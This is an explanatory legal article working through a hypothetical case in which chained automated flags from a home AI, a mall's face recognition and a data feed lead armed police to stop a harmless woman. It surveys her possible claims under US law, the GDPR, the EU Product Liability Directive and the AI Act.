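Lena must describe a plausible claim before a court lets her demand documents, but at first she may not know that the feed exists. After that stage, she can question witnesses under oath and subpoena companies she has not sued. The mall may record over its footage within weeks, so her lawyer should ask everyone to preserve their records at once.

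Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, Lena can collect all her damages from any one party whose fault contributed to an indivisible injury. That party then has to recover the others' shares from them. Most states have restricted the rule. Suppose a jury awards $20,000 for therapy and lost pay and $80,000 for distress, and assigns the mall 30% of the fault. If nobody else can pay, the mall owes $100,000 under the traditional rule but only $30,000 in a state that has abolished it. California keeps the rule only for financial losses, so the mall would owe $20,000 plus 30% of $80,000, or $44,000.

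People may be unable to sue in federal court over a flag that had no further consequences. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau compared only first and last names and marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let the 1,853 people whose reports went to businesses sue for damages over the false alert, but not the rest. Lena's flag left the system that created it, so this ruling should not prevent her from suing.

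### Police, federal agencies and secret evidence

Section 1983, a civil-rights law, lets people sue state and local officers who violate the US Constitution. Police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and stronger grounds to make an arrest. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), officers frisked a teenager at a bus stop because an anonymous caller said he had a gun. The Supreme Court ruled the search unlawful because nothing showed that the caller was reliable, but left open whether a report of a bomb would need less support. Lena's lawyers would argue that the mall's flag, like the anonymous call, wasn't shown to be reliable. The city's lawyers would respond that the flag warned of a danger serious enough to need less support, as a bomb report might.

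The officers can also argue that they relied on others. *United States v. Hensley* (1985) allows police to stop someone because of another department's bulletin, as long as that department had reasonable suspicion. If it did not, the stop is unlawful, but the officers may still have a good-faith defence to a lawsuit. Under qualified immunity, which now provides most of that protection, officers owe damages only if earlier decisions had made it clear that conduct like theirs was unlawful. Lena would struggle to find such a decision about a chain of automated flags.

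The Supreme Court considered a lost cancellation in a criminal case, *Herring v. United States* (2009). Alabama officers arrested a man on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn five months earlier without updating its database. They learned of the mistake within minutes, but by then they had found drugs and a pistol. The Court let prosecutors use this evidence because the error was isolated and merely negligent, and suggested that reckless record-keeping might be different. The ruling does not decide when someone can claim damages, but it suggests that Lena should look for earlier cancellations that failed to arrive.

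A city has no qualified immunity, but under Section 1983 it is liable only for its own policies and customs. A rule to send armed officers without checking whether a flag has been withdrawn could be such a policy. Lena could also sue under state law, as the Kenwood students did, alleging negligence and false imprisonment, though states have their own immunity rules.

Section 1983 does not normally apply to a federal screening agency. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court made it almost impossible to bring new kinds of claim against federal officers directly under the Constitution. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets Lena sue the government itself if she first files a claim with the agency within two years, but the Act excludes claims about decisions that involve policy judgement.

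*Martin v. United States* (2025) shows how uncertain that exception is. The Supreme Court revived a lawsuit by a Georgia family whose house FBI agents had raided by mistake. But it held that the exception can apply even to claims such as assault and false imprisonment by law-enforcement officers, and told the lower court to reconsider whether it applied to the raid. The agency's choice of a threshold for sending police looks like policy, but ignoring a mandatory instruction to check the flag does not, so Lena's case could depend on whether the agency's manual required that check.

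The manual may be secret, and the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. Courts sometimes dismiss a case that cannot continue without that evidence. Maher Arar's American lawsuit over being sent to Syria failed without a ruling on the privilege. In 2009 a federal appeals court refused to let him seek damages from officials under the Constitution, saying that creating such a remedy was up to Congress. The redress programme for travellers can correct a watchlist record but does not pay compensation.

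### What the FTC can order

The FTC can act against a company even when no individual would win a lawsuit. To prove a practice unfair, it must show that the practice is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. To make that case, the FTC would need the mall's test results, complaints and error counts.

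The Rite Aid order suspended the company's use of face recognition and required it to delete the pictures and any software models built from them. The company also had to tell outside firms that had received them to do the same. If it later uses a similar system, it must test for errors, notify the people it adds to the database or acts against, and investigate complaints. Similar terms could force the mall and the feed's operator to make sure corrections reach everyone who received the original flag. But Lena could not sue under the FTC Act, customers received no money under the Rite Aid order, and the FTC cannot impose such terms on the police.

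### European data protection

| European claim | What Lena must prove | Records she would need |
|---|---|---|
| Data-protection claim, against a company | A breach of the rules, damage, and a link between them | The list of recipients, the flag itself, an explanation of the scoring |
| Product liability, against a manufacturer | A defect, a covered type of damage and a causal link, but not fault | A medical report, the software's version and release date, the cancellation log |
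| National fault law, against the mall | Usually carelessness, damage and a causal link | Staff instructions, the threshold, past false alarms |
| National or human-rights law, against the state | Usually an unlawful or disproportionate stop | The dispatch log and the reasons for the stop |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets Lena ask each company for her data, normally for free and within a month. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in 2023 that a company must usually name the actual recipients of a person's data if that person asks. Lena should therefore be able to learn about the feed from the home AI's maker, and about the mall from the feed's operator.

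Under Article 26, companies that jointly decide why and how to process personal data are joint controllers, and Lena can exercise her rights against any of them. Article 82 makes each company involved in the same unlawful processing liable for all the damage, unless it proves that it was not responsible in any way. In *Fashion ID* (2019), however, the CJEU held that a clothing shop with a Facebook button on its website shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook then did with the data. By that reasoning, the home AI's maker would probably share responsibility for posting the welfare concern but not for the mall's use of it.

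Lena's best argument against the mall is that it misused a concern about her health. Article 5 requires companies to collect data for specified purposes and not to use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Treating a sleepless woman as a threat is hard to reconcile with looking after her health.

Article 19 comes close to requiring the cancellation that nobody received. A company that corrects or erases personal data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Lena would argue that withdrawing the concern corrected it, and the maker would reply that the concern was accurate when posted. Even if she won that argument, Article 19 doesn't set a deadline in seconds for telling recipients.

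To receive money, she must prove damage as well as a breach. Distress can count as damage, and the CJEU has rejected any minimum level of seriousness. Awards can be small. In a 2024 case about Facebook data, Germany's highest civil court suggested that €100 could be enough for mere loss of control over personal data, but diagnosed post-traumatic stress should justify much more.

### When a flag is itself a decision

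Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Each company in Lena's chain could argue that it only supplied information and that the next company made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected that defence from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency gave her the score but would not disclose how it weighted the factors, and said that its customers made the decisions.

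The CJEU held that producing a score is itself a decision if the score plays a "determining role" in what the recipient does. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If the bank's refusal had been the only decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score, and the bank could not have explained it because it lacked the information.

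Whether the ruling applies to the home AI depends on what the mall usually does after a welfare concern. If it forwards a flag for nearly everyone with one, the concern plays much the same role as SCHUFA's score. If it forwards a flag for 2 in 100, after adding footage and purchases, the concern is only one input. Showing that Lena would not have been stopped without the concern is not enough, because that doesn't establish what the mall normally does. She would need the mall's records for everyone with a welfare concern, not just her own file.

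The mall's flag is a better candidate for Article 22 if police almost always respond to it. If a guard seriously reviewed the footage before the mall sent the flag, Article 22 could cease to apply, because the flag would no longer be solely automated. A dispatcher's review afterwards may make less difference. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the SCHUFA ruling as covering scores that bank staff nearly always follow. But the case was about private lending, and a court might not extend the ruling to a flag sent to police.

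If Article 22 applies, the mall needs a contract that makes the automated decision necessary, a law that authorises it, or Lena's explicit consent. Her agreement to let a home assistant watch her sleep would hardly count as explicit consent to a threat assessment. She would also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 ruling on another credit-scoring company, the CJEU required a clear explanation of how the company had used the person's data, and left disputes over trade secrets to a regulator or court.

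The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider package of digital reforms. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents national governments, agreed its position on the package in October 2026, but negotiations had to wait for Parliament. The existing article therefore remained in force.

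A separate directive governs police data, and an agency's own national-security work generally falls outside EU law. But the CJEU held in 2020 that EU law applies when a government makes telecoms companies hand over data for national security. Lena could therefore have a claim against a company that supplied her data, even if EU law gave her none against the agency.

### Liability for defective software

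The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in the original text (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). A home AI placed on the market earlier normally stays under the 1985 rules, which did not clearly cover software. A later update could bring it under the new rules if it changed the product substantially, for example by connecting it to the feed for the first time.

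National parliaments must also turn the directive into law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and that five countries had made no known public progress. If a country is late, Lena cannot directly enforce the directive against a private company.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other connected products, and the preamble gives smart homes as an example. The home AI's maker therefore cannot treat the feed as irrelevant. The maker is also liable for a defect in a connected service if it supplied the connection or consented to it, but not if it only made the connection technically possible.

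The maker might argue that a welfare concern is information, which does not count as a product. In 2021 the CJEU used similar reasoning under the old rules to reject a claim over a newspaper health tip that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Lena should therefore base her claim on the software's failure to deliver the cancellation rather than on the wording of the concern.

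Lena would also have to show a type of damage that the directive covers. Medically recognised psychological injury qualifies, but a breach of privacy alone does not. If the armed stop frightened her badly but left her with no diagnosable condition or other covered damage, she would have no claim under these rules.

If several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, Lena can recover all of it from any one of them. Under Article 13, someone else's contribution to the damage does not reduce the liability of a company whose product was defective. The home AI's maker therefore cannot reduce what it owes by blaming the dispatcher, and no disclaimer in its terms of service can remove its liability. Lena still has to prove that the defect was one of the causes, and the maker could reply that the police would have come anyway because of the footage and the knives.

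Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant records, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

Some of the most useful records belong to companies that Lena may not be suing. Germany's new law lets courts order disclosure from third parties, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In a lawsuit against the home AI's maker, a German court could order the mall's software supplier to produce its logs. The supplier could refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and its refusal would not create a presumption against the maker.

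The mall is usually a user of software, not a manufacturer. The directive also doesn't easily fit a public agency that writes its own screening program, because it covers products supplied or used commercially. If the agency bought the program from a company, Lena might still be able to sue that company.

### The AI Act and the withdrawn liability directive

The EU's AI Act mainly creates duties that regulators enforce, not a right to damages. These duties fall on providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them. Providers of high-risk systems must build in logging and human oversight, and their suppliers must give them the technical help they need. Deployers of these systems must assign competent people to oversee each one and generally keep its logs for at least six months. High-risk uses include dispatching emergency services, identifying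 people remotely by their faces, and some police profiling. An ordinary home assistant probably isn't high-risk.

These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. An amending regulation moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk systems covered by product-safety laws, such as those for machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

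The delay also affects claims for compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The directive gives the example of a product that lacks logs the law required it to keep. Lena cannot rely on a logging duty that has not started, so a supplier with poor records may be in a better position until the end of 2027 than afterwards.

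Some of the Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack, and normally need permission from a court or independent authority. This restriction does not cover a mall that scans faces for its own security, but the GDPR does. The Act also bans using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. Lena's flag might fall outside that ban because of the camera footage of her behaviour.

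The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. The word "exclusively" could matter to Lena because, if the screening agency or the police also used the system for ordinary law enforcement, they could not rely on the exclusion for that use.

A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with claims against careless users such as the mall. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have made claims easier to prove, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under certain conditions. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) notes that the Commission would consider a revised proposal or another approach. For now, a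 fault claim against the mall depends on national law.

### Whether to name one answerable party

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have produced fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Member states would have had to fit its presumptions into different national systems of fault, but those systems still differ without it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach.

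Existing law helps Lena by letting her pursue more than one party. Where joint liability applies, she can already collect her full damages from whichever party can pay. Courts can also adjust responsibility to the facts. A rule that always blamed the feed's operator would be unfair if the mall had received the cancellation and ignored it, and the other parties would have less reason to prevent the next false alarm if they never had to pay.

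But joint liability helps only after she has proved that somebody is liable. Proving that might take technical experts, several sets of logs and lawyers in more than one country, and the case might cost more than she could recover. A party named in advance could pay her first and then argue with the others about who was at fault. British law on self-driving cars works roughly this way. Under an Act of 2018, the insurer compensates the victim of an accident that the car caused while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. A second Act, passed in 2024, requires every authorised self-driving car to have a named company that answers for how it drives.

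Lena's chain has no insurer, as a car does, and no obvious accident, as a car claim usually does. The feed's operator would be the most practical first payer, because it knows who posts flags and who receives them. It would need insurance and a right to recover money from the mall, the home AI's maker and the state. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether every armed stop of a harmless person qualifies, even one the police had good reason to make.

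The operator might respond by refusing to relay any welfare concerns, which would protect people like Lena but leave others without help. A first-payer rule would probably still be better for her than several lawsuits, at least for modest losses. But she would not learn why the agency sent armed police unless lawmakers also gave a court or independent body access to the classified records.
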